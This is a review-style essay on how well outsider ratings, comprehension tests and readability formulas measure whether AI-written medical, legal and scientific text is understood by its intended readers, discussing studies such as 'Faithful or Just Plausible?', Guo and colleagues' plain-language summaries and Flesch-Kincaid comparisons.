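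The laypeople were also outsiders, because other people had written the messages. The clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters and the AI's 1,471. Among the clinicians' replies, laypeople tended to prefer the longer ones. A patient who discussed a drug with her doctor last week may be content with a single line that looks curt to a stranger. If so, the patients would have rated the clinicians' replies somewhat higher than the laypeople did.

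*Faithful or Just Plausible?* offers better evidence of a conflict. In that study, five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers to the same 30 medical posts. The table gives average scores on scales from 1 to 5.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
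| Laypeople: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

Physicians ranked the three chatbots in the reverse of laypeople's order for ease, most likely because a complete answer contains more to read and more terms to know. But the physicians' ranking matched laypeople's rankings for clear steps and for trust, although the differences in trust were small. Laypeople evidently got something from the fuller answers even though they found them harder.

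The conflict also appeared within ChatGPT's 30 answers. Those that physicians scored as more complete (r = −0.38) or more accurate (r = −0.37) were harder for laypeople. Neither pattern appeared for Claude or Gemini. However, ChatGPT answers that physicians scored as more logically consistent were easier for laypeople (r = 0.41). The researchers calculated 45 such correlations, of which about two would pass the usual significance test by chance. Eight passed, so chance probably doesn't explain all of them, but it could explain any one.

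The physicians made no error, because nobody asked them to predict what laypeople would find easy. But a developer would be wrong to train a chatbot for patients on physicians' completeness scores alone. The reward model would learn to score fuller answers higher, and the chatbot would become harder for patients to follow. Ordinary patients might have more difficulty than these ratings indicate, because the laypeople were about 25 years old on average and all had a degree or were studying for one.

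### People in a conversation and people who read it later

A patient or learner who rates an answer to someone else's question is still partly an outsider. Studies of conversations can avoid this by collecting ratings from the person who took part as well as from people who read the transcript.

For *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) had 51 people chat with a search assistant about things they really wanted to know. Other people played the assistant because the systems of the time weren't good enough, so these are not ratings of AI output. The users scored their satisfaction from 0 to 4. Nine outsiders, in groups of three, then read transcripts and scored them, trying to take the user's point of view.

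The outsiders' combined score matched the user's exactly for 33% of conversations, or for 62% if the top two grades count as one. When all three outsiders agreed on whether a user had been satisfied, the user agreed with them 91% of the time. When they split two to one, the user agreed with the minority 36% of the time.

Chu and colleagues take this as a sign that majority voting may not suit such ratings. But the majority was still right almost twice as often as the dissenter, so a developer who has only outside raters does better to follow it. The finding is more useful as a reason to ask actual users about the items on which raters split.

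The researchers also had the outsiders reconsider their scores and discuss their disagreements. Agreement among the outsiders rose from a kappa of −0.13, slightly worse than chance, to 0.96, but their accuracy hardly improved. The share of conversations on which they matched the user's score exactly stayed between 31% and 38%.

In 33 conversations, the user's rating and the outsiders' were at least two grades apart, and in 29 of them the user was less satisfied. The outsiders' large errors were therefore mostly overestimates of satisfaction. Most clinicians who estimated patients' literacy also tended to guess too high. Among the users who gave a reason, eight had found the replies too short and three too long. Two complained that the assistant was slow, which an outsider reading a finished transcript would hardly notice.

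*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) compared users' and outsiders' ratings of four chatbots designed to show empathy. In 1,920 conversations, people acted out emotional situations with a chatbot and then rated it. Outsiders later read the conversations and answered the same questions. Their scores correlated only weakly with the users' scores (0.32).

Users' ratings also separated the four chatbots and varied with whether the situation was happy or sad, but outsiders' ratings reliably set apart only one chatbot. After averaging over many conversations, Svikhnushina and Pu found an ordinary correlation of 0.97 between users' and outsiders' ratings, but a rank correlation of only 0.61. We would expect this gap if one chatbot was much better or worse than three similar ones. Anyone who reported only the 0.97 would wrongly conclude that outsiders could choose between the similar ones.

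These chatbots are several years old, and the users were playing a role, so even they were not reporting on their own troubles. GPT-4 was given the same conversations with detailed instructions, and its ratings correlated with the users' at 0.58, higher than the human outsiders' ratings did.

Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) used newer models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*. Half of the 314 conversations were about the user's own emotional experience, and half about an assigned topic such as the piano. Three outsiders rated each of 96 conversations and were told to judge as if they were the user.

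The outsiders' ratings of conversation quality correlated with users' ratings at 0.35 for the assigned topics and 0.14 for the emotional conversations. The second correlation is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 50. The study had no comparison group without the instruction to imagine being the user, so we don't know whether the instruction helped a little or not at all. It clearly didn't make outsiders good substitutes for users, which is consistent with Eyal and colleagues' experiments on perspective taking.

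Users liked a conversation much more when they felt that the chatbot's style resembled their own, with correlations of 0.75 for emotional conversations and 0.67 for assigned topics. The outsiders seem to have missed this feeling, since their ratings of the resemblance had no reliable link with users' ratings. In one conversation about taxes, the user began formally while the chatbot kept saying things like "huh", and the user's style then loosened. The user rated the resemblance 2 out of 5, while the outsiders rated it 4.33 on average. The outsiders may have noticed mainly that the two styles had converged by the end.

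Outsiders' ratings matched users' liking more closely when they judged something visible in the text. For the assigned topics, their ratings of the chatbot's consistency correlated with users' liking at 0.47, compared with 0.35 when they tried to rate the conversation as the user would. With 46 conversations, that difference could easily be due to chance. But it suggests an experiment in which raters report what they see in a text and the developer uses data from users to work out what those observations mean for users.

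Search engines have a similar problem, since most of their labels come from people who did not type the query. In *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences*, Thomas and colleagues (2023) used labels from Bing searchers as their standard. With a suitable prompt, a language model matched those labels better than third-party workers did. Here too, the researchers could measure the outsiders' accuracy only because they had labels from some searchers.

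### Predictions across social groups

If outsiders do badly because they differ from the readers they judge for, raters from those readers' social group should do better. Two studies have tested this on text that people wrote, not on AI output.

In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) analyzed ratings of 2,338 comments on YouTube videos from three US news channels. Democrats, Republicans and Independents said whether a comment offended them and predicted whether it would offend the other groups. The table shows how well the members of each group agreed with one another, and how well other groups' predictions agreed with their opinions. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

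| Group judged | Agreement within the group | Democrats' predictions | Republicans' predictions | Independents' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.176 | – | 0.140 | 0.183 |
| Republicans | 0.139 | 0.127 | – | 0.163 |
| Independents | 0.208 | 0.145 | 0.171 | – |

Opposing partisans were slightly worse at predicting what would offend a group than the group's own members would have been by giving their own opinions. Independents did as well as members or slightly better. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

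The low agreement within groups matters more. Agreement among Republicans was only 0.139, so no prediction of what "Republicans" find offensive could fit most of them closely. Patients presumably vary a great deal too, so a rater asked whether "the patient" will understand an answer has no single correct response to give, but a rater asked what share of patients will understand it does.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people to label the emotions in their own social media posts. Six other people labeled each of the 729 posts. Three of them shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Labelers could choose one or more of 27 emotions, or "neutral".

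Li and colleagues scored the labels with F1, which combines precision (the share of the rater's labels that the author also chose) with recall (the share of the author's labels that the rater found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Raters from the author's own group averaged an F1 score of 0.30 when identifying the emotions authors said they had expressed, and other raters averaged 0.28. The difference is statistically reliable but tiny, and both groups missed most of the emotions. For comparison, if an author labels a post with four emotions and a rater chooses three, one of them correct, precision is 33%, recall is 25%, and F1 is 0.29.

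Raters did well when a post named its emotion, for instance with the word "happy", and badly otherwise. One author introduced a pet dove and labeled the post with love, excitement and optimism. A stranger of the same age, gender and race has no special way of knowing that the author felt these emotions. Language models did better than either group of raters on most emotions, and telling the models the author's age, gender and race barely improved their labels.

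Matching raters to readers may still help in judging clarity, even though matching on age, gender and race brought only a small gain. Whether a patient understands an answer depends more directly on how well she reads and what she knows about medicine, and neither study matched raters on traits like these. A panel with the right mix of ages and races would not necessarily include people who left school at 14.

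### How often outsiders get the order wrong

Developers who train models on comparisons mainly need outsiders to choose the same output from each pair as the people addressed would. The formula from the trivia experiments converts the correlation between two sets of ratings into the chance that both put two randomly chosen items in the same order, but it is only approximate for ratings on a short scale. Chu and colleagues directly counted the pairs that were put in the same order.

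| Study | Correlation with users' own ratings | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Numaya and colleagues, emotional conversations | 0.14 | about 55% |
| Svikhnushina and Pu | 0.32 | about 60% |
| Numaya and colleagues, assigned topics | 0.35 | about 61% |
| Chu and colleagues, before discussion | – | 71% to 79%, depending on how they combined the ratings |

Random guessing would order 50% of pairs correctly. The outsiders made substantial ordering errors in all three studies, and in the emotional conversations they did barely better than chance. The results from Chu and colleagues look better partly because Chu and colleagues counted only pairs in which the same user had given the two items different ratings, which excludes the closest pairs. Discussion among the outsiders did not improve their ordering.

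Some of these errors come from random differences between a few raters, which a larger panel would reduce. In the study by Svikhnushina and Pu, the outsiders' agreement on the overall rating was only α = 0.11. The reliability of an average of k raters is

reliability = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

For three raters this gives a reliability of 0.27, so the score's expected correlation with anything else cannot exceed √0.27, or 0.52. If the researchers averaged the three ratings, dividing the observed correlation of 0.32 by 0.52 gives roughly 0.62, the correlation we might see with an unlimited number of outsiders. Those outsiders would put about 71% of pairs in the right order, instead of 60%. The remaining 29% would reflect errors that the outsiders share and randomness in the users' own ratings.

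In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, physicians' completeness scores for ChatGPT answers had a correlation of −0.38 with how easy laypeople found the answers. At that correlation, choosing the answer with the higher completeness score would identify the one laypeople find easier in about 38% of pairs, which is worse than chance. Ranking the three chatbots by completeness would also put them in the wrong order for ease. These are errors only if someone uses the scores to judge ease for laypeople, but that could easily happen unnoticed when physicians give a single overall quality score.

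The other studies don't establish that outsiders rank outputs in the wrong order. Kim and colleagues' reversal between cardiology and endocrinology is within the margin of error. In ELI-Why, the learners never saw the explanations that the crowdworkers had rejected, so the two groups' rankings can't be compared. The studies of offense and emotion measured agreement on labels, which falls whether outsiders choose a label too often or attach it to the wrong texts.

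All the users' ratings in the table measure satisfaction or liking, so they don't show how well outsiders can tell which of two texts readers will understand better.

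## Comprehension tests of AI-written text

A patient can find "hold tonight's dose" perfectly clear and still take her tablet because she doesn't know that "hold" means "skip". Testing readers' comprehension takes longer than asking them to rate a text's clarity, so developers would save a lot of work if those ratings could replace a test.

Some researchers still rely on readers' own ratings of how easy a text is to understand. Im and Färber (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, asked people from other technical fields to compare summaries of computer science papers with versions that GPT-4o mini had simplified. In 73 of 92 judgments, the readers said the simplified version made the paper's main objective easier to understand, but nobody tested whether they had understood it.

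Emergency patients failed to notice most of their own misunderstandings, which is a reason to distrust ratings like these. But the ratings would still be enough for a developer to choose between two texts if readers gave higher ratings, on average, to the text they understood better.

### Human and AI summaries with similar ratings

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, collected ratings and test scores for the same texts. They used 50 abstracts of biomedical papers, each with a human-written *plain language summary*, a short account of a technical document for people without training in the field. GPT-4 wrote six more summaries of each abstract, each from a different prompt. Four prompts each emphasized one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness to the abstract), a fifth emphasized all four, and a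 sixth emphasized none.

The readers were 150 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. None had medical training or had taken graduate courses in biology. For each summary, a reader answered three multiple-choice questions, on the study's motivation, methods and results, and rated the summary's simplicity and coherence from 1 to 5. The summary then disappeared, and the reader wrote down what they remembered. Finally, the reader saw the summary and the abstract side by side and rated the summary's informativeness, background information and faithfulness. The researchers collected 1,346 complete sets of answers.

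Readers rated the human and GPT-4 summaries similarly. No GPT-4 version did significantly better than the human one on any of the five ratings. The only version that did significantly worse on any was the one meant to be informative, which readers thought gave too little background. The GPT-4 summaries meant to be simplest got the lowest ratings for simplicity.

On the test, by contrast, readers answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human summary. The questions were the same for all seven versions of an abstract. Guo and colleagues plotted the average score for each version without printing the numbers, but they did print how many questions readers answered correctly at each level of familiarity with the topic. Based on these counts, the average score across all versions was about 54%. The amount that readers remembered did not differ reliably, although they write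 in their discussion section that it did.

The human summaries' advantage is uncertain for two reasons. Llama 3 drafted the questions and people checked them, but Guo and colleagues don't specify whether Llama 3 worked from the abstract or the human summary. If it used the human summary, that text was sure to contain the answers, while GPT-4 may have left some of them out. Each participant also saw only one version. If that means one of the seven kinds of summary, only about 21 people read the human ones, and if those readers happened to be unusually careful, the human summaries would have outscored all six AI versions.

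### Why ratings predicted scores but missed the gap

Guo and colleagues also found that ratings predicted test scores, which seems to contradict their main result. They fitted a model of this form to each of the five ratings:

score = average + reader effect + abstract effect + β × rating + error

The reader effect accounts for some people generally scoring higher than others, and the abstract effect accounts for some abstracts being easier than others. In the data the researchers considered most reliable, β was between 0.037 and 0.048, so a rating one standard deviation higher went with a score about 4 percentage points higher. Each of the three questions was worth 33 points, so this is about an eighth of a question.

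The model compares individual readings, regardless of which version each person read. Someone who already knows a little about asthma will probably find any summary of an asthma study easier and score higher on it. Such differences between readers link ratings to scores even if readers give all seven versions the same average rating.

Comparing versions means averaging over many readers, so most of these personal differences cancel out. Suppose human summaries raise scores by 8 points, perhaps because they state a study's purpose more directly, and readers rate them a tenth of a standard deviation higher. With a β of 0.04, that difference in ratings predicts a gain of only 0.4 points. Ratings would have to differ by two standard deviations to predict the 8-point gain. The two findings are therefore compatible, but only the gap in scores that ratings miss matters to a developer choosing a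 system.

The link was also weak for individual readings. In the full data, the scores had a standard deviation of about 34 points and β averaged about 0.033, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.1. The formula from the trivia experiments implies that the higher-rated of two readings would have the higher score about 53% of the time. But a three-question test is a noisy measure of understanding, and a longer one would probably show a stronger link.

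### Who took the test

Of the participants, 58% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 17% had a master's degree or doctorate, and only one had not finished high school. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who read with difficulty, who might benefit more from simple wording and might also be worse at judging what they have understood.

Many of the participants may not have read carefully. For their stricter analysis, Guo and colleagues kept only readings in which the person passed an attention check and the reading time fell in the middle half, which left 459 of the 1,346 readings. The time filter alone should remove about half, so roughly a third of the rest apparently failed the attention check, which only asked about the text's main topic.

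Self-described experts scored about 24%, compared with 52% for people who had never encountered the topic and 63% for those somewhat familiar with it. Guo and colleagues suggest that the experts were overconfident. But the study excluded people with medical training, and guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of the self-described experts were probably answering at random.

Filtering by time also has a drawback, because removing the slowest quarter excludes people who struggle with the text, the readers a plain language summary should help most. It excludes careful readers too, since people who spent longer tended to score higher.

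The comparison of human and AI summaries used all 1,346 readings, including any by people who guessed the answers. People who guess score about the same after any text, so including them probably made the human summaries' advantage look smaller than it was among people who read the summaries.

### Simplified texts compared with the originals

Guo and colleagues didn't test readers on the abstracts alone, so GPT-4's summaries may have been worse than human ones and still much clearer than the abstracts. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) at Google compared original texts with AI-simplified versions, using 4,563 adults and 31 short texts on six subjects. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the simplified versions, which were meant to keep all the information.

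The researchers randomly assigned people to read the originals, the simplified texts or both. People with a background in the subject could not take part. Each text had two five-option questions. Participants said how confident they were in each answer and how easy they found the two questions.

When people could look back at the text, they scored an average of 44.3% with the originals and 48.2% with the simplified versions, a gain of 3.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain varied a lot by subject.

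| Subject | Change in score | Reliable rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers from the PubMed database | +14.6 points | Yes |
| Finance | +5.5 points | Yes |
| Aerospace and computer science | +3.8 points | No |
| Law | +3.5 points | Yes |
| Biology news, and literature and philosophy | about −2 points on average | Yes, in both |

The last change in score is calculated from the overall gain of 3.9 points. All six subjects had about the same number of participants, which implies that the two remaining subjects averaged (6 × 3.9 − 14.6 − 5.5 − 3.8 − 3.5) / 2, or −2 points. The interval for the PubMed texts extended about 6 points in each direction, so this drop is probably indistinguishable from no change, and the gains in law and in aerospace and computer science could easily be due to chance.

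In biology and literature, simplification made readers more confident without making them more accurate. A developer who relied on their confidence would have concluded that simplification had improved comprehension. Across all subjects, confidence rose by 0.24 and ease by 0.33 on scales from −2 to 2. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is not a good proxy for comprehension.

The scores also show how much readers still failed to understand. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. If everyone who doesn't know an answer picks an option at random, and g is the chance of being right that way, then

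share who know = (score − g) / (1 − g)

With five options, g is 0.2, and the formula gives 30% for the original texts and 35% for the simplified ones. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so some may have rushed, and motivated readers would probably do better. Even so, a gain in comprehension doesn't mean that most readers understood the text.

### Summaries that leave things out

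Readers can't take into account what a text leaves out. *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments, each with about 200 online workers, and this problem is easiest to see in the first. A science writer summarized ten research papers at two levels, for a high school student and for a college-educated adult. The third and most complex version used sentences from each paper.

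People who had never heard of a paper's topic were 1.16 points more confident, on a five-point scale, that they had understood the simplest version than the most complex one. But the simplest version contained 48% of the facts in the most complex one, so a reader could correctly feel that they had understood it and still know less about the study.

In the third experiment, GPT-3.5 explained difficult details instead of omitting them. Its simplest summaries kept 98% of the facts, and their confidence advantage among the least familiar readers fell to 0.42 points. Omitting details may therefore have produced much of the original advantage. Length could also explain some of the drop, since these summaries averaged about 1,000 words and the complex versions averaged 483. August and colleagues did not test whether readers understood the summaries.

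Readers who knew more about a topic found all the versions about equally easy, but in the first two experiments they skipped more of the simplest one. Each summary had five sections that readers had to click to open. The most familiar readers skipped 0.68 more sections of the simplest version than of the most complex one in the first experiment, and 0.90 more in the second. The section on the study's limitations accounted for 25% of all skipped sections, compared with the 20% expected if readers had skipped sections at random.

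The evidence about readers familiar with the topic is limited. In the first experiment, the most familiar group supplied only 26 of 597 readings. In the second, readers claimed to have written research papers on the topic in 54 of 573 readings, although nobody had claimed this about the same ten papers in the first. August and colleagues had stopped requiring workers with the best records, so some of these people were probably careless rather than expert. In the third experiment, moderately familiar readers skipped the most sections in the middle version, not the simplest.

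### Personalized summaries and their costs

One way to serve different readers is to write each of them a different summary. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 people who had no medical background. Each person first read three expert-written summaries from Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 at least three questions about the abstract, and the system then used the conversation to write them a summary.

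Participants scored 9.83 out of 12 on the personalized summaries and 9.03 on the expert-written ones, a difference of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Of the 50 participants, 27 scored higher on the personalized summaries and 13 scored lower. They also rated the personalized summaries higher on all nine qualities they were asked about, by an average of 0.29 points out of 5, so the ratings and the test scores favored the same summaries.

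Participants' ratings would not have shown who understood more, because they were practically unrelated to test scores, with correlations no larger than 0.08 in either direction. In a sample of 50, however, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.35. Ten people also got full marks on the personalized summaries, so the test could not distinguish between them.

Personalization may not explain the higher scores. Everyone read the expert-written summaries first, so practice could have helped with the personalized ones. The personalized summaries were also shorter, averaging 285 words against 398, and participants had already learned something about the topic from the chatbot's answers.

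Chan and colleagues then measured the risks of personalization in five models. When GPT-5.2 received a reader's profile written as a first-person life story, the share of its statements that agreed with the source abstract fell from 98% to 92%. The share of its explanations from outside the abstract that PubMed passages supported fell from 64% to 49%. An unsupported explanation isn't necessarily false, because the checking system looked at only five passages. With the same kind of profile, the small model Qwen3-4B introduced or reinforced biased framing in 6.5% of its summaries, but GPT-5.2 never did.

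A comprehension test can easily miss factual errors in AI-written text. If a summary explains a medical study correctly but adds an invented fact about the disease, its readers can get full marks and believe the invented fact. Someone still has to check the text against its source.

### Court opinions and medical reports

Ratings and tests also agreed in an experiment on US Supreme Court opinions. In July 2023, Ash, Kesari and colleagues (2024), in *Translating Legalese*, gave each of 120 people one summary for each of five cases from a set of 15. Each summary was either a professional one from the legal website Justia or one that GPT-4 had written at a seventh-grade level. Half of the participants had no college degree.

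Readers of GPT-4's summaries correctly said which way the court had ruled about 80% of the time. The average for all participants was 74%, which suggests about 68% for readers of the Justia summaries. After correcting for guessing between the two options, about 60% of the GPT-4 group and 36% of the Justia group knew the answer. Readers also found GPT-4's summaries clearer and were more willing to share them with a friend, especially if they had no degree.

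Some participants may have known the answers already. The cases included *Dobbs v. Jackson*, which had ended the constitutional right to abortion a year earlier, and *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which had established a right to same-sex marriage. Random assignment keeps this from favoring either kind of summary, but the 80% figure may overstate what people learned from GPT-4's text.

Research on AI-simplified medical reports has relied heavily on ratings. The review *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* covers 38 studies with a total of 387 lay evaluators, or about ten per study. Its main outcomes were evaluators' ratings and scores from readability formulas. The phrase "twice as easy" in NIHR Sheffield BRC's *AI set to make medical scan reports twice as easy to understand* therefore does not necessarily mean that patients understood twice as much.

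According to The ASCO Post, researchers in Munich alternately gave 200 cancer patients either the standard report of their CT scan or a version simplified by Llama 3.3 70B and reviewed by a radiologist. Average reading time was two minutes for the simplified reports and seven for the standard ones, and patients found the simplified reports much easier to understand and more helpful, according to ReachMD's *AI Revolutionizes Patient Understanding of CT Reports* (2025). The trial was open-label, so patients could know which kind of report they had, which may have influenced their ratings. About 6% of the model's findings were inaccurate before clinicians corrected them, and patients could hardly have detected these errors themselves.

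Other studies tested what readers understood. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, participants answered 82.2% of questions correctly after reading reports that ChatGPT had simplified, compared with 62.2% after reading the originals. Scores rose from 61.8% to 88.7% for discharge summaries and from 53.7% to 80.3% for MRI reports. For pathology reports, the rise from 51.3% to 61.2% could be due to chance.

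Studies that measured both self-rated and tested comprehension usually found that the two changed in the same direction. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries* describes an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which 553 adults each read two original discharge notes and two that GPT-4 had put into plain language. Self-rated understanding, confidence and test scores all rose with the plain-language notes for each of the four diagnoses. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability* also found improvements in both perceived and tested comprehension, among 800 patients in a clinical setting.

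Ratings probably work here because the differences are so large. Readers notice that a discharge note full of abbreviations is harder to read than a plain version. Guo and colleagues compared human and AI summaries that were all supposed to be plain, and readers did not notice which ones had taught them more. Developers comparing two recent chatbots, or two versions of the same one, usually face similarly small differences. Even when the difference is large, ratings can be wrong on some subjects, as the confident readers of Google's simplified biology texts show.

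Many of these experiments tested many people on very few texts. *AI summaries clarify lung screening results* describes a 2026 survey of 1,815 US adults in which AI summaries improved comprehension, most among people with lower self-rated literacy. The survey used only three screening reports, according to RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports*. The trial in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* used a single report. Adding participants would make the results for these reports more precise, but wouldn't show whether AI does as well with others.

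### Questions that common knowledge answers

People can't answer a good test question without the text. Suppose a developer compares two versions of the message to the patient on warfarin. One tells her to "hold" tonight's dose and the other tells her to "skip" it, and both tell her to call her clinic in the morning. The developer asks three groups of 100 people the same two questions. Two of the groups each read one version. The third reads no message and learns only that the patient takes warfarin and has had an abnormal blood test. The numbers are invented.

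| Question | No text | "Hold" version | "Skip" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom should she call in the morning? | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| How many warfarin tablets should she take tonight? | 10% | 60% | 95% |

The first question shows almost nothing about the text. Readers of both versions score very well on it, but 85% of people can answer it without any message, because calling the clinic is what most people would do after an abnormal result. The second question works because the correct answer, "none", isn't what people would assume. Only 10% get it right without a message, and the two versions' scores are 35 points apart.

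A no-text group also improves the correction for guessing. People don't guess at random, so the developer can replace g in the formula with the no-text group's score. With this correction, for the question about tablets, "hold" informed (60 − 10) / (100 − 10), or 56%, of the people who would otherwise have been wrong, and "skip" informed 94%.

None of the studies by Guo, Guidroz, Chan, Ash and their colleagues included a group that answered the questions without seeing the text. Guidroz and colleagues excluded people with a background in the subject, after pilot studies suggested that they might answer from what they already knew. This reduces the effect of specialist knowledge, but it doesn't remove questions that anyone could answer without reading the text.

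### Writing and scoring the rest of the test

Questions should require readers to use the information, not just recognize it. Asking for the number of tablets does this, but readers could answer a question with "hold it" among its options just by recognizing the phrase. For the study of personalized summaries, Chan and colleagues had GPT-4o draft ten questions for each abstract using Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks learning goals from remembering facts up to tasks such as applying and evaluating them. Three medical annotators then chose four of the ten.

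Choosing the questions brings experts' judgment back into the test. When the three annotators chose questions for the same ten abstracts, their selections overlapped by only 41% before discussion. Several sets of questions can be equally good, but different experts may test different things. That matters less for the warfarin message, because a clinician can say exactly what the patient has to do.

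The questions should also be fair to every version. Guidroz and colleagues wrote theirs from the original texts before seeing Gemini's simplified versions, so if a version had dropped a fact, its readers would have lost points. Omissions aren't penalized this way in ratings, as the short summaries in August and colleagues' first experiment illustrate.

People taking a comprehension test should normally be able to look back at the text, since a patient can reread a message at home. Guidroz and colleagues tested people with and without letting them look back. Scores were up to about 9 points lower when they couldn't, but people who read the simplified versions still scored about 4 points higher than those who read the originals. In an earlier pilot with longer texts, the researchers worried that people were searching for answers instead of reading, so they used shorter texts in the main study.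 Another precaution is to avoid repeating the text's words in the questions.

It also helps to try the questions on a few readers first. Ash and colleagues asked which area of law each case concerned, and 96% of answers were correct, so the results could not show a difference between the two kinds of summary. A question that almost everyone gets wrong has the same problem. But a developer who only wants to know whether a message is safe should keep an easy question if the answer matters. If 96% of patients correctly answer a question about tonight's dose, 4% still get it wrong.

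Written answers can reveal misunderstandings that multiple-choice options don't cover, but they are harder to collect and score. In Google's pilot studies, many were too short to be useful. Guo and colleagues scored what readers remembered by counting how many of their words matched the summary. A patient who repeated the text's wording would score well under this method, but one who paraphrased it as "don't take any warfarin this evening" would get almost no credit.

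## Readability formulas and simulated readers

A comprehension test needs new readers for every text, and a developer may want to score thousands of chatbot answers overnight. Many developers and researchers therefore use software in place of a proxy rater. The oldest method is a *readability formula*, an equation that estimates difficulty from surface features such as sentence and word length. More recently, researchers have asked language models to rate texts for clarity, or have used them as *simulated readers*, prompted or limited so that they respond as a given kind of reader would.

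### What the formulas count

Rudolf Flesch published his Reading Ease formula in 1948:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Most texts score between 0 and 100, and a higher score means an easier text. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, from 1975, turns the same two ratios into a US school grade, so here a higher score means a harder text:

Grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

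The weights in readability formulas come from regressions on how well people understood sample passages. Flesch used schoolchildren's answers to test questions. Kincaid and colleagues used enlisted personnel in the US Navy, who filled in words missing from a passage. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) quotes Flesch's warning that children's test results were "not the best criterion for general readability". He would have preferred data on how easily adults read, but none were available.

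The message to the patient on warfarin reads, "Your blood is clotting a little too slowly. Hold tonight's dose. Call your clinic in the morning." It has 17 words, 3 sentences and 23 syllables, or 5.67 words per sentence and 1.35 syllables per word. Its Flesch Reading Ease is 206.835 − 5.75 − 114.46 = 86.6. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 2.21 + 15.96 − 15.59 = 2.6, so by this measure an eight-year-old could read it.

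Scrambling the words within each sentence produces "Slowly too your a clotting is little blood. Dose tonight's hold. Morning the in clinic your call." Nobody could follow this, but its scores are the same as before because none of the counts has changed.

| Version of the message | Reading Ease | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| "Hold tonight's dose" | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| The same message, scrambled | 86.6 | 2.6 |
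| "Skip tonight's dose" | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| "Don't take any warfarin tonight" | 75.7 | 4.3 |

Replacing "hold" with "skip" removes the ambiguity, but the scores stay the same because both words have one syllable. The last version is probably the safest, but it scores almost two grades harder because "warfarin" has three syllables, so a developer who chose the message with the lowest grade level would reject it.

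The formulas can still help sort ordinary prose by difficulty, because people who write about difficult things tend to use long words and long sentences. That link weakens once someone writes to score well on the formula. A chatbot trained to lower the grade level of its output can do so by splitting sentences, whether or not that makes the text clearer.

### Formulas and readers' ratings

Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, reviewed how researchers measure the readability of plain language summaries. Flesch-Kincaid was the most popular measure in the 18 relevant papers they found from 2013 to 2025. They then compared eight formulas with human ratings that August and colleagues had collected for 60 summaries of ten scientific papers. Readers had rated how easy each summary was to read, from 1 to 5. Five language models also rated the summaries.

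The table gives each method's correlation with the average human rating. Cachola and colleagues also report Kendall's tau (τ), a rank correlation. If there are no ties, (1 + τ) / 2 is the share of pairs of texts that the method orders as the readers did.

| Method | Correlation with ratings | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 | 62% |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.36 | 60% |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 | 58% |
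| Gunning Fog | 0.21 | 56% |
| Flesch-Kincaid | 0.16 | 54% |
| Spache | 0.13 | 52% |
| Automated Readability Index | 0.10 | 51% |
| Linsear Write | −0.06 | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.56 | 68% |
| Mixtral | 0.54 | 71% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.54 | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.52 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 67% |

Flesch-Kincaid, the most popular formula in the field, did little better than chance. Reading Ease did somewhat better using the same two ratios, words per sentence and syllables per word. The difference must come from the weights. Relative to syllables, Flesch-Kincaid gives sentence length nearly three times as much weight as Reading Ease does, and sentence length may have mattered little to these readers. Dale-Chall, which did best, checks words against a list of familiar ones.

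These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 60 summaries. The true correlation behind the 0.16 estimate could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.4, and the uncertainty is even larger than that range suggests because the summaries cover only ten papers.

Readability formulas can overstate a text's difficulty because they count the syllables of a technical term but don't measure whether the text explains it. One summary describes a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome, which it explains as "a very serious lung disease". Readers rated the summary 4.05 out of 5 for ease, but Flesch-Kincaid put it at grade 13.9, and six of the eight formulas placed it at college level or above.

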